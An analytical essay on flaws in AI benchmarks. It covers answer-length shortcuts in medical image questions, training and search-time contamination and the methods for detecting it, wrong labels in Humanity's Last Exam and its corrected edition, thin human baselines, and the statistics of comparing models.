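If the length edits lowered accuracy by making questions more confusing, models should choose all the wrong options more often. After the edits, they chose the lengthened options 9.47 points more often but the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. In another test, which showed models only the options, they chose the correct option 6.79 points less often after it was shortened. The difference was only 0.27 points in the 21 pairs where the text had stayed the same.

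Extra words may still have made some wrong options more medically plausible. Medical experts reviewed 150 of the edited questions, judged 142 valid, and had minor concerns about the other 8.

The length edits reverse the clue by making a wrong option at least five characters longer than the correct one. A model that always picks the longest option therefore goes from right to wrong, whereas if the options were equally long, it would sometimes guess correctly. The 6.58 points therefore somewhat overstate how much the original clue helped compared with guessing.

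The effect also varied between models. MedGemma 27B lost 9.3 points on the length edits. GPT-5.4 lost 1.8 points on length, 1.4 on absolute words and 0.5 on spatial phrases, all within sampling error. So these clues may explain little of a frontier model's score, even if they are common in the questions.

### Why text-only accuracy can fall below chance

Wang and colleagues also built a repaired test set that shares the paper's name, MedQA-MM. They started with 4,432 questions from three of the datasets, scored them for difficulty and dependence on the image, and removed or repaired those with shortcuts, which left 1,000. Text-only accuracy on these questions is 5.21% and options-only accuracy is 12.33%, while random guessing on the source datasets would get 20% to 26%.

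If the text contained no information about the answers, text-only accuracy would be near chance. It is probably so much lower because of how the questions were selected. If designers keep only the questions that a model got wrong from the text, as with the B-Clean filter, that model scores 0% when it repeats its answers. Different models don't always choose the same option, so a group of models scores somewhat higher. *OVO-S-Bench* reports the same pattern on two of its question types, where GPT-5.4 got 9.5% and 10.0% from the text alone and chance is 25%. It also attributes these low scores to a filter that left questions whose most plausible option is wrong.

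The text of the repaired set therefore still contains a clue about which option is wrong. On five-option questions, someone who ruled out a text-only model's choice and guessed among the other four options would be right about 24% of the time instead of 20%.

This may help explain why models did slightly better on MedQA-MM when given only the image and options (28.47%) than when also given the question (26.59%), though it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An AI judge reviewed 300 wrong answers and found that the question's text had overridden the image in 32 of them. Selecting hard questions can also select faulty ones. Medical experts classified 70 other errors and attributed 29, the largest group, to problems with the question or its data. A score on MedQA-MM is therefore a poor estimate of how well a model reads ordinary medical images.

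### Clues that also exist in practice

A model that uses a patient's age may be reasoning well, since a doctor should use it too. Wang and colleagues largely agree, and recommend keeping clinically necessary context. Whether age is a shortcut depends on what the score is meant to show. Age belongs in a test of diagnosis from all the available information, but if the score is meant to show how well a model reads X-rays, age can raise it without the model reading the image. The length of the correct option is a flaw in both kinds of test, because doctors aren't given a list of options when they diagnose real patients.

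Even a clue that exists in practice may be missing in the cases where a model is needed. One question in the study asks which of five X-rays best indicates a genetic disorder of collagen, a protein that strengthens bone. The correct X-ray shows a metal rod that surgeons put in to support the bone. Given the X-rays and options without the question, a Qwen3-VL model chose it, and its explanation mentioned the rod. Treated patients often have such rods, but a child still waiting for a diagnosis probably won't have one.

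A model can also give too much weight to a detail. Asked about a patient with liver disease, GPT-5.4-mini correctly answered echinococcosis, a tapeworm infection. When researchers added that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter, the model switched to amebic liver abscess and gave the patient's language as a reason, although the case mentioned no travel or other exposure.

The researchers chose that example because it was striking. They also removed or neutralised details such as race, occupation and housing in 302 existing questions, which changed average accuracy by only −1.3 to +0.3 points, depending on the model family.

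Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers publish scores for the full input, the options alone, the text without the image, and the image with the options. A clinic that will give a model each patient's age and history may care most about the full-input score. If the clinic wants an independent reading of the scan, it also needs to know how much of that score the model can get without the image.

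## Contamination by test material the model has seen

Contamination helps a model only if it has seen the test items, their answers or their source material, either in training or during the test, whereas any model that reads a question can use a clue in its wording, even if it has never seen the test.

A correct answer alone can't show how a model arrived at it. Suppose a model picks vitamin C when asked which vitamin prevents scurvy. If it learned this from medical texts, it used background knowledge, which will also help with other questions about scurvy. If it picked the longest option, it used a shortcut, which works on other questions written in the same way. If it had already seen this question with its answer key, it may know nothing about scurvy.

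What counts as contamination also depends on what the test is meant to measure. Training on a paper about batteries is ordinary learning if the test measures knowledge of batteries. But if the test measures whether a model can read a table from that paper, the model may answer from memory without reading the table.

Seeing a test item beforehand doesn't always raise a model's score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) distinguishes whether a model saw an item from how much that changed its score. Most detection methods address only the first.

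### Four routes

1. The items and their answers get into the training data, usually because someone posted them online. According to *MMBench-Live* (2026), the developers of Llama 2 found contamination in more than 16% of the questions in MMLU.

2. The training data include the papers or images that researchers used to make the benchmark. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, compared benchmark images with 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. They found an extremely close match for 19.8% of the images in SLAKE-En, a set of medical image questions. With a different model for comparing images, the share was only 4.2%. A close match suggests a shared source but need not be a copy.

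3. The training data contain near-copies, such as paraphrases or translations. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on paraphrased MMStar questions with their images. Its score on the original questions rose from 37.8% to as much as 62.4%. (The template-generated questions for VSI-Bench are a borderline case, because they teach a model the test's regularities and not its items.)

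4. A model with web access finds the items, answers or source material during the test. This can happen even if its training data were perfectly clean.

### Recalling a paper instead of reading the evidence

Claim verification is especially vulnerable to the second route because its claims usually come from published papers. A model that learned a paper's findings in training may give the right verdict without using the evidence provided.

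Suppose a model has memorized a paper's finding that a drug cut pain scores by 12 points and a placebo cut them by 5.

| Claim | Evidence shown | Correct label | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug beat the placebo | Original | Supported | Supported |
| The placebo beat the drug | Original | Refuted | Refuted |
| The drug beat the placebo | Altered: drug 5, placebo 12 | Refuted | Supported |

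A model that remembers a paper's result can judge an altered claim without reading the evidence. If the evidence is altered instead, the remembered result no longer matches it, and a model that relies on memory will get the answer wrong. SciClaimEval's edited tables and figures therefore guard against recall as well as against clues in the claims.

Altering the evidence gives only partial protection. A model that has memorized the original numbers might detect the change and answer "refuted" for that reason alone. Benchmark makers could prevent this by including alterations that leave the claim supported, such as changing a drug's effect to 15 points. Altering the evidence also does not help if the altered items and their labels are in the training data.

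### Searching for traces of the test

The most direct check is to search the training data for strings of words that also occur in the test. Outsiders can rarely do this, since most developers don't publish their training data, and a search for exact strings misses paraphrases and translations. The results are also easy to misread. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter removed 0.19% of the training documents because they overlapped with 62 benchmarks, but this figure doesn't show how much of the benchmarks those documents contained. In a corpus of 10 million documents, 0.19% would be 19,000 documents, which could cover every item in several tests.

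Researchers who cannot inspect a model's training data can search the web for test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) combined a web search for MMLU questions with probes of what six models could recite. In science and engineering, the probes suggested a memorisation rate about 38 percentage points higher than the web search did. Some of that gap may come from material the search missed, but a model trained on the subject can also reconstruct a standard phrase that was not in its training data.

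Another method checks whether a model gives unusually high probability to the published order of the test questions. Researchers can compare the probability of that order with the probabilities of 999 random shuffles. If the model wasn't trained on the test file, the published order would rank first only about once in 1,000 tries. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and a file whose order carries no meaning, so questions sorted by topic could cause a false alarm. It would probably not detect training on the same questions scattered over many web pages.

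Completion tests give a model the start of a question and ask for the rest. Later stages of training can hide what a model memorised, and even a perfect completion doesn't prove that the model needed its memory to answer correctly. Park and colleagues tried order and completion tests on image models they had deliberately contaminated, and found neither reliable.

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes AI agents that reanalyse the data behind published claims, and includes a separate test for recall. An agent received a paper's reference and claim but no data, and had to state the effect size. The researchers flagged the paper if the answer was within 0.05 of the published value (in Cohen's d, a standardised measure of effect size). Their results were largely robust to this check. A lucky guess can also fall within 0.05, so some flagged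 papers may not be contaminated.

*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests whether models can tell real citations from false ones, checks for contamination using the models' reports of which papers they recall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 87% of the valid papers it reported recalling and 50% of those it didn't, so memory may have helped it. Part of the gap arose because it declined to judge 24% of the papers it didn't recall. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 84% of the valid papers it reported not recalling, so its good results probably don't depend on recall alone, though a model's report of what it recalls can be wrong.

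### Papers from before and after the training cutoff

If models rely on remembered results, they should do better on papers published before their training data end. *Matter-of-Fact* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) tested this with about 8,400 claims generated from materials science papers. Half the claims were false, and the models had to judge each claim's feasibility without seeing its source. The intervals in the table use the usual formula for a difference between two scores.

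| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.1% | 66.4% | −0.3 points | −2.4 to +1.8 |
| o4-mini | 69.4% | 70.5% | −1.1 points | −3.1 to +0.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2% | 66.1% | +1.1 points | −1.2 to +3.4 |

Jansen and colleagues conclude that contamination plays no significant role in these scores. A large effect looks unlikely, but a gain of a point or two is possible. The true intervals are wider than those shown, because the claims come from only about 500 papers and claims from the same paper aren't independent. The models may well have been trained on many of the earlier papers without retaining the details the claims are about.

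The comparison also assumes that older and newer claims are equally hard. In *Reconstruction* (2026), which tests whether models can recover a paper's main idea from its bibliography, seven models matched the real idea an average of 2.7 percentage points more often for papers from before their cutoffs. But the two groups of papers differed in size, field and year, and in machine learning the gap was often absent or reversed. The paper therefore warns against attributing the 2.7 points to memorisation. Developers' stated cutoffs may also be inexact.

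### Rewording the questions

Evaluators can also change a question's wording or numbers and see whether the score falls. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* on small models they had trained from scratch. They included in the training data up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about the same as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum.

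The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers. No reported score on these versions exceeded 0.04%, or two problems out of 5,000. Even a single copy made the models better at predicting the text of the reference solutions, although it hardly changed their scores. A detector that measures how familiar a text is to a model could therefore find exposure that had no practical effect.

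These models were tiny, with at most 344 million parameters, and without contamination they could solate almost no competition problems, so they had little ability to generalise from a memorised solution. The contamination was also heavy, with 100 copies making up about 2% of the largest model's training text. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) also reports forgetting during further training, but found that one exposure could raise accuracy on multiple-choice tests by up to 3 points under a standard training budget.

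Singh's experiment gave the opposite result on rewording. He wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values to insert. The correct value was an arbitrary private fact that no model could work out from the task. He trained two versions of each model, one on the facts for half of the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest, so for each task, one version had seen the fact and the other had not. On tasks whose facts they had not seen, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing.

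| Model and task language | Gain, original wording | Gain, paraphrased | Gain, restructured task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 points | 3.2 points | 3.3 points |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 points | 7.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 points | 10.3 points | 5.6 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 points | 4.1 points | 4.5 points |

Paraphrasing barely reduced the gains. Singh's models only had to remember which value went with a label that stayed the same in every version, while Schaeffer's had to reproduce a whole solution. A drop on reworded questions can therefore reveal memorised text if the new version isn't harder, but a model that has seen the test material may show no drop. This matters for claim verification because the remembered fact may be as short as "the drug worked".

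The gains don't carry over to other benchmarks. Singh repeated each fact 32 times in each of two formats and weakened the trained adjustments when he ran the models. Other settings would have produced different gains.

### Shuffled options and edited images

*Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of contamination in image benchmarks, one where the model saw only the text of an item and one where it saw the text and image together. The paper's main test moves the correct answer to a different position among the options. If a model memorised the position, its score should fall.

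To check the shuffling test, the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with 1,340 ScienceQA test questions mixed into its training data. This raised its score on those questions by 9.0 points on average. After they shuffled the answer options, the model still scored 5.9 points higher than a clean model that had not been trained on the questions. About two-thirds of the gain remained after shuffling, so the drop in score greatly understates how much contamination had inflated it.

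On the ScienceQA test questions, the scores of 11 of the 12 ordinary models that Song and colleagues examined changed by less than 2 points after shuffling, and many rose. The other model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped 2.4 points. Song and colleagues count a drop of 0.2 points as minor contamination, but that is only about three of the 1,340 questions. Even the 2.4-point drop is roughly at the edge of sampling error, since many individual answers changed in both directions. Song and colleagues conclude that contamination is significant in these models, which is too strong for this benchmark. Claude's 5.3-point drop on 2,000 ScienceQA training questions is clearer evidence, though developers may legitimately train on those.

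Song and colleagues hide key words in image captions and ask the model to fill them in. They then repeat the test with the captions translated into Chinese and back. A model that does better on the originals may have memorised them, but translation can also make a caption less natural and its missing words harder to guess.

A third check tests whether a model can answer correctly without the image, but it can't distinguish contamination from shortcuts. Song and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B answered 25.6% of MMStar correctly from the text alone and treat this as a sign of leakage, although guessing among four options gets 25%. They had told the model to say when it didn't know, which should reduce guessing but may not eliminate it. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese image benchmark, attributes its models' accuracy without images to test-taking heuristics, not contamination.

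Park and colleagues edited the image so that a different option became correct, much as SciClaimEval edits a table. In a photo of a road sign, for example, they changed the speed limit from 35 to 45. GPT-4o wrote a description of the new scene, an image generator drew it with the original layout, and people discarded any picture that didn't make the answer clear. This left fewer than 500 of MMStar's 1,500 questions. The table shows results for clean models and for models trained on the test questions three times.

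| Model | Original MMStar images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, contaminated | 50.7% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, contaminated | 99.0% | 56.0% |

The clean models improved on the edited images because these tended to show the relevant detail more clearly, while the contaminated models did worse. Other methods missed some of the contaminated models. For instance, LLaVA's accuracy without images fell from 19.4% to 8.7% after this training, so a search for unusually high no-image scores would not have flagged it.

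Park and colleagues flag a model if it scores lower on the edited images than on the originals. This rule could miss mild contamination on MMStar, because the edited version is much easier than the original. Clean LLaVA gains 31.5 points on it, so a contaminated model that gained only 5 would not be flagged. The rule can also flag exposure that didn't raise the model's score. When the researchers mixed another benchmark, RealWorldQA, into a large training set, the model scored 51.8% on the original images, against 52.1% for the clean model. It still counted as contaminated because it scored 1.8 points lower on the edited images, a difference of eight questions out of 440. The method also works only for questions that depend on the image.

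### Finding the answers during the test

Deep research agents, which search the web over many steps before answering, can find a test's answers online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three degrees of leakage. The search results may link to the benchmark, a page may contain the question or its source passage, or a page may contain both the question and its answer.

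In a test on six medical benchmarks, Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent, retrieved pages containing the answer for 24% of the questions from MedMCQA, an older set of Indian medical entrance exams, but for only 1% to 8% on the other five. When it found the answer to a MedMCQA question, its final reply was correct about 95% of the time. Excluding these questions lowers its MedMCQA accuracy by about 2.5 points, from roughly 87% to 85%.

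The paper's headline claim that contamination inflates scores by up to 4% is harder to defend. The 4% matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (24.8%) and its score on those where no benchmark-related link appeared (20.8%). But the agent found the answer to only three of the 149. Excluding those three questions, its score would be 23.3%, so explicit answers account for about 1.5 points. Links alone had no consistent effect, and on MedQA the agent did worse on questions where they appeared.

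Leakage can also be frequent but have little effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the answers to 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it could evidently answer nearly all of the questions without those pages, since it scored 97% without search and 99% with it.

Search can raise accuracy much more when the model doesn't already know the answer. When o4-mini could retrieve only papers from before each claim's source, it judged 71% of the *Matter-of-Fact* claims correctly. Without the date limit, its search could return the source paper or later papers citing it, and accuracy rose to 90%. Whether this is contamination depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. It would invalidate a test of predicting results, but finding the relevant paper is part of the task in the full version of SciFact. The same question arises for Valyu, another research agent, which had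 a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA. That benchmark's questions come from research articles, and its standard format supplies the abstract as evidence.

Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluators give all agents the same closed collection of documents and that developers publish the agents' queries and visited pages. A closed collection removes the leak but makes searching easier than on the open web. If developers publish the visited pages, agents can still search realistically, and evaluators can remove the affected questions afterwards.

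### The release of the MMMU answers

The MMMU team used to keep the test answers private by scoring submissions on a server. It released the answers on 12 February 2026, according to its code repository, MMMU-Benchmark's *MMMU Benchmark*, although an outdated sentence further down the same page still describes them as withheld. Anyone can now download the answers and score a model locally.

The release of the answers can't have affected models whose training ended before it, though some of the questions came from websites and textbooks that may already have been in their training data. For later models, a high test score is weaker evidence of ability unless the developer explains how it kept the answers out of training. Developers who can score the test locally can also try many versions of a model on it and keep the best one, which inflates the score even if no model trains on the answers.

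The release changes little for scores on the validation questions, whose answers were already public, or on MMMU-Pro, whose answers were available to Chandak and colleagues in 2025. Before the release, if a model did much better on the public validation questions than on the hidden test questions, evaluators could suspect that it might have memorised the public ones. They can no longer make that comparison because both sets are now public.

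One benefit of the release is that outsiders can check the answers. In April 2026, Yue and colleagues corrected the answer choices for a psychology question in the test set.

### Private and renewed tests

Keeping a test private blocks the easiest route into training data, but it also prevents the scrutiny that has exposed many of the flaws in public benchmarks. Contest participants found wrong labels in SciClaimEval because they could inspect its items, and Madaan and colleagues could look for image shortcuts in 23 benchmarks because the questions were public. Users of a private test have to trust its owner to find such problems. Nor does the test stay fully private, since testing a proprietary model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

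A benchmark maker can publish some items and hold back others from the same source. Outsiders can examine the public items. An unusually large gap between a model's scores on the public and held-back items suggests contamination, but small gaps are hard to detect. If a model scores about 80% on two sets of 1,000 independent items, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 3.5 points.

Other benchmarks replace their questions regularly. LiveBench uses recent sources and frequent updates, LiveCodeBench keeps adding new programming problems, and *MMBench-Live* applies the idea to images. New items can still contain shortcuts, and someone has to check their labels each time. Scores from different editions aren't directly comparable, because a lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder. To account for this, evaluators can run older models on each new edition while those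 models remain available.

Claim verification benchmarks are well suited to being renewed with fresh test items because new papers appear every day. A benchmark could take claims from papers published after the tested models' training cutoffs, alter the evidence for half of them, and publish everything after scoring the models. Outsiders could check the labels only after the results came out, and the items would then be of little use for testing the next generation of models.

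## Wrong labels, human baselines and statistical error

If an item has the wrong label, a model loses the point for answering it correctly. Suppose a claim verification benchmark has 1,000 items, and 50 of the labels are wrong. A model that judges every claim correctly scores 95%. A model could score higher only by making some of the same mistakes as the annotators, so a score of 97% would mean it had matched at least 20 wrong labels.

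Suppose model A scores 93% on this test and model B scores 95%. If a model's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, its true accuracy is (s − e)/(1 − 2e), where s is its score and e is the share of wrong labels. That gives 97.8% for A and 100% for B, so B is more accurate. But the mistakes may be related, because a model can learn wrong answers from leaked test items or share a misconception with the annotators. The table shows a case where B matches 40 of the wrong labels and A matches none.

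| | Correct labels matched (of 950) | Wrong labels matched (of 50) | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 930 | 0 | 93% | 98% |
| B | 910 | 40 | 95% | 92% |

Model A's true accuracy is 6 points higher than model B's, but its measured score is 2 points lower. B would rank higher even with a much smaller advantage on the wrong labels, since it only has to match 11 more of them than A does. With 5% wrong labels, a lead of more than 10 points is safe from this kind of reversal. The risk is therefore greatest near saturation, where the best models are often only a few points apart.

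### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, about 14% of which require both an image and text. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Reviewers with graduate degrees checked whether the questions followed the guidelines but weren't expected to fully verify the reasoning behind each answer.

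FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reviewed HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions using human experts and its own AI tools. It found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). HLE's makers responded with their own audit. Alibaba researchers later checked the whole test, and *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a corrected edition.

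| Auditor | Questions | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Experts and AI tools compared answers with the literature | 29% contradicted (95% interval: 25% to 33%) |
| HLE's makers | Sample of 200 | Students solved the questions, then discussed apparent errors with the authors and organisers | 15.4% disputed |
| HLE's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers, with a chance for the author to reply | About 18% disputed |
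| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Experts and AI models checked each question, answer and explanation | 668 confirmed, 1,143 revised, 689 unresolved |

Much of the gap between FutureHouse's 29% and the HLE makers' 18% comes from how the auditors counted. HLE's makers report that their rate for biology, chemistry and health would rise from 18% to 25%, at the edge of FutureHouse's interval, if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. They argue that a lone reviewer may miss an old paper that justifies the answer. That is a fair point, but a question's author also has a reason to defend the question. The 15.4% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 20% based on 200 questions.

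### How filtering for difficulty collects wrong labels

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) accepted only questions that several leading models got wrong, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. A question with a wrong answer key easily passes this filter, because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answers, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. Removing the questions that the models solve leaves 190 sound ones. If the filter also keeps all 50 faulty questions, their share rises from 5% to 21%. HLE's filter was about this strict: roughly 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed it. Expert reviewers then have to find the faulty questions among those left. FutureHouse blamed the incentives for the errors it found, since contributors could win up to $5,000 for a question that the models couldn't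 answer.

### Wrong, ambiguous and disputed labels

A label is wrong if competent readers who understand the question in the same way would reject it after checking it. The remedy is to replace the answer. For example, Zhai and colleagues worked out small cases for one mathematics question and found that the reference formula failed.

A label is ambiguous if the question has more than one reasonable reading. One HLE question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of terrestrial matter, and the official answer is oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of this element, and predictions suggest it would be a solid, so someone could reasonably exclude it. The question needs rewriting, because changing the label wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

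Experts may also read a question the same way and still disagree about the evidence. HLE gives a one-hour limit for using an opened single-dose ampoule in a sterile environment, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the relevant American standard as requiring immediate use. Until someone settles such a dispute, scoring either answer as wrong is arbitrary, and it is better to leave the item out of the main score.

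The categories can be hard to tell apart. Another HLE question is about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another checks it. The task is to say what share of the draft should be accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 1, because the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory. But the question describes a practical check, so an engineer could defend the original answer.

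### What changed in the corrected edition

Many of the 1,143 revised questions had faults only in the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The table shows accuracy on the text-only questions, averaged over five runs. The last column covers only items whose question or answer changed.

| Model | All text questions: original → corrected | Changed questions: original → corrected |
|---|---|---|
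| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 14.2% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% → 38.2% | 14.2% → 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% |

Each model's overall gain is about a quarter of its gain on the changed questions, so the changes must have affected about a quarter of the text questions. The overall gains of 8 to 12 points are much larger than the published margins of sampling error. HLE's makers report 25.3% ± 1.7 for GPT-5, and that margin doesn't account for wrong labels.

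The corrections separated two tied models but otherwise left the overall ranking unchanged, because most of the leads were large. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. Its 2.3-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 comes from roughly 560 questions and is probably within sampling error.

After correction, every model did better on the changed questions than on the test as a whole. The filter would explain this, since earlier models may have failed many of these questions only because the labels were wrong. But AI models also helped to flag suspect answers and suggest corrections. Although experts made the final decisions, some corrections may still favour answers that models tend to give, which would overstate the gains. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, though Qwen3-Max-Thinking's gain was not unusually large.

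Artificial Analysis now lists the original HLE as a legacy test in *Intelligence Benchmarking* and uses the 1,000-question HLE-Diamond instead. HLE's makers plan a regularly updated edition, HLE-Rolling, for when models reach the score limit set by the wrong labels.

### What "human level" rests on

The human score of 93.8% in *SciVer* comes from two experts who each judged the same 40 claims and together were right in 75 of 80 judgments. Ho and colleagues based SciClaimEval's human baseline on 80 items, 45 with tables and 35 with figures, and two people judged each item.

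The table gives 95% intervals from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual formula for small samples and high scores. The narrower interval treats every judgment as independent, which overstates the precision because two people's judgments of the same claim provide less information than judgments of two separate claims. The wider interval counts each item only once. For SciClaimEval, I treat macro-F1 as if it were accuracy.

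| Human baseline | Score | Counting judgments | Counting items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciVer, all claims | 93.8% | 86% to 97% | 82% to 98% |
| SciVer, analytical claims | 90.0% | 70% to 97% | 60% to 98% |
| SciClaimEval, tables | 87.9 | 80 to 93 | 75 to 95 |
| SciClaimEval, figures | 89.6 | 80 to 95 | 75 to 96 |

*SciVer* reports that human experts scored 90.0% on analytical claims and GPT-4.1 scored 70.8%. But the human score comes from only 20 judgments, 18 of them correct, and even the narrower interval around it just includes 70.8%. The experts may well be better, but 20 judgments are too few to tell by how much. Ho and colleagues report a large gap between people and o4-mini on figures, where the model scored 78.1 on the development set. That gap is probably real, but it could be only a few points.

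Some apparent human errors may be faults in the labels. SciClaimEval's two judges disagreed on 9 items (6 tables and 3 figures). Each item has only two possible verdicts, so exactly one judge contradicted the label each time, which accounts for 9 errors. The judges' average scores imply about 17 to 19 errors in total, so the rest must come from four or five items on which both judges contradicted the label. In SciVer, annotators agreed on 94.0% of the labels before a third expert settled the differences, and the human score is almost the same. A model that scored 96% would not clearly be better than the experts.

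The people in these tests were also a narrow group. SciVer's annotators were computer science graduate students with at least two peer-reviewed publications. Its claims cover eight areas of computer science, so the two judges presumably worked partly outside their own specialities. SciClaimEval's judges were graduate students and AI researchers, but 29% of its items come from medical papers, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a medical researcher would do.

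Neither description of the human tests includes a time limit or a list of permitted tools. Someone with an hour, the full paper and software for measuring bar heights would probably do better than someone with two minutes and a screenshot. A test of whether a model checks claims as well as a journal's reviewers should compare it with reviewers in that field, working with their usual time and tools. HLE's main results include no human score. It is "expert-level" because experts wrote the questions, and no single person could be an expert in all its subjects.

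### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, luck in the choice of items affects both of them. A paired test takes this into account by looking only at the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose models A and B, with scores of 93% and 95% on 1,000 items, have these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 920 | 10 |
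| **A wrong** | 30 | 40 |

If only B answers b of the n items correctly and only A answers another a correctly, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(a + b − (b − a)²/n)/n. Here it is 0.63 points, which gives a 95% interval of 0.8 to 3.2 points for B's lead. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests gives a standard error of 1.06 points and an interval of −0.1 to 4.1, which doesn't rule out a tie.

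McNemar's test applies the same idea. If the models were equally good, each of the 40 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about once in 450 tries.

The test assumes that the labels are correct. If 11 of the 30 items that only B was scored as getting right are mislabeled, and the other labels are correct, A is actually ahead by 21 to 19. Evaluators can check for this by auditing only the 40 items on which the models disagree. With two possible verdicts, every other item adds the same amount to both scores, whatever its label.

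A paired test requires results for each item, which developers often don't publish. Stanford AIMS Lab has collected such results for 19 models on 1,792 HLE questions, but 61% of the entries are missing. If the gaps were random, two models would share only about 270 questions. The results also come from more than one source, so some differences may be due to how each source ran or graded the models.

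### Items that share a paper or an image

If a model misreads the axis of a graph, it may get every claim about that graph wrong. When items come in groups of m, with an average correlation of ρ within each group, the variance of the score is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the items were independent.

SciClaimEval has 1,664 items from 180 papers, or about nine per paper. If we assume a correlation of 0.1 between scores on items from the same paper, the standard error would be about 35% larger than if all items were independent, and the benchmark would give as much information as roughly 900 independent items. The effect can be much larger. On DROP, correlation between related items tripled the standard error.

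Grouping items can also reduce the standard error. In SciClaimEval's pairs, a model that is too lenient tends to get the supported version right and the refuted one wrong, so its mistakes partly balance out. For the SciTrue team's three-model combination without the pairing rule, the standard error is 1.26 points when calculated by pair and 1.33 by item. Grouping by pair doesn't account for the correlation between different claims from the same paper, so evaluators should calculate the standard error by paper, which also keeps both versions of a claim in the same group.

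### Repeated runs, prompts and graders

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Let pᵢ be the probability that it answers item i correctly. With n items and k runs, the variance of the average score is

[Var(pᵢ) + mean(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/k]/n

Repeated runs reduce only the second term. Suppose a model always gets 600 of 1,000 items right, always gets 200 wrong and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 200 right. The standard error of its score is 1.45 percentage points with one run and 1.30 with five. More runs can't make up for having few items. Artificial Analysis runs each question in one science test five times, but the test has only 40 questions.

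*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from November, measured consistency on 544 simple prompts, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but averaged only 85.8% on a measure that requires consistent success across repeated runs and variants. Much of that drop is to be expected, because four independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still useful to someone who needs a model to be right every time, but it doesn't reveal a separate weakness.

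The choice of prompt can change scores more than chance variation between runs does. On MSVEC2, adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-4o's average F1 by 0.14. The strict prompt in *SciVer* may lower the scores of models that already reject too many true claims. A ranking based on a single prompt therefore partly reflects how well each model suits that prompt.

A program that extracts verdicts from model responses can also fail. In Ho and colleagues' results, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B has a macro-F1 of 26.3 on the development set, lower than it would get by always answering "supported" (about 35) or always answering "refuted" (32). The most likely explanation is that many of its responses contained no verdict the program could recognise, which would mean the score partly measures whether the model followed the output format.

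For short free-form answers, evaluators often use another model as the grader. HLE uses o3-mini, with a prompt that tells it only to compare the response with the official answer, not to solve the problem. This keeps the grader's own answer out of the score, but also prevents it from catching a wrong label.

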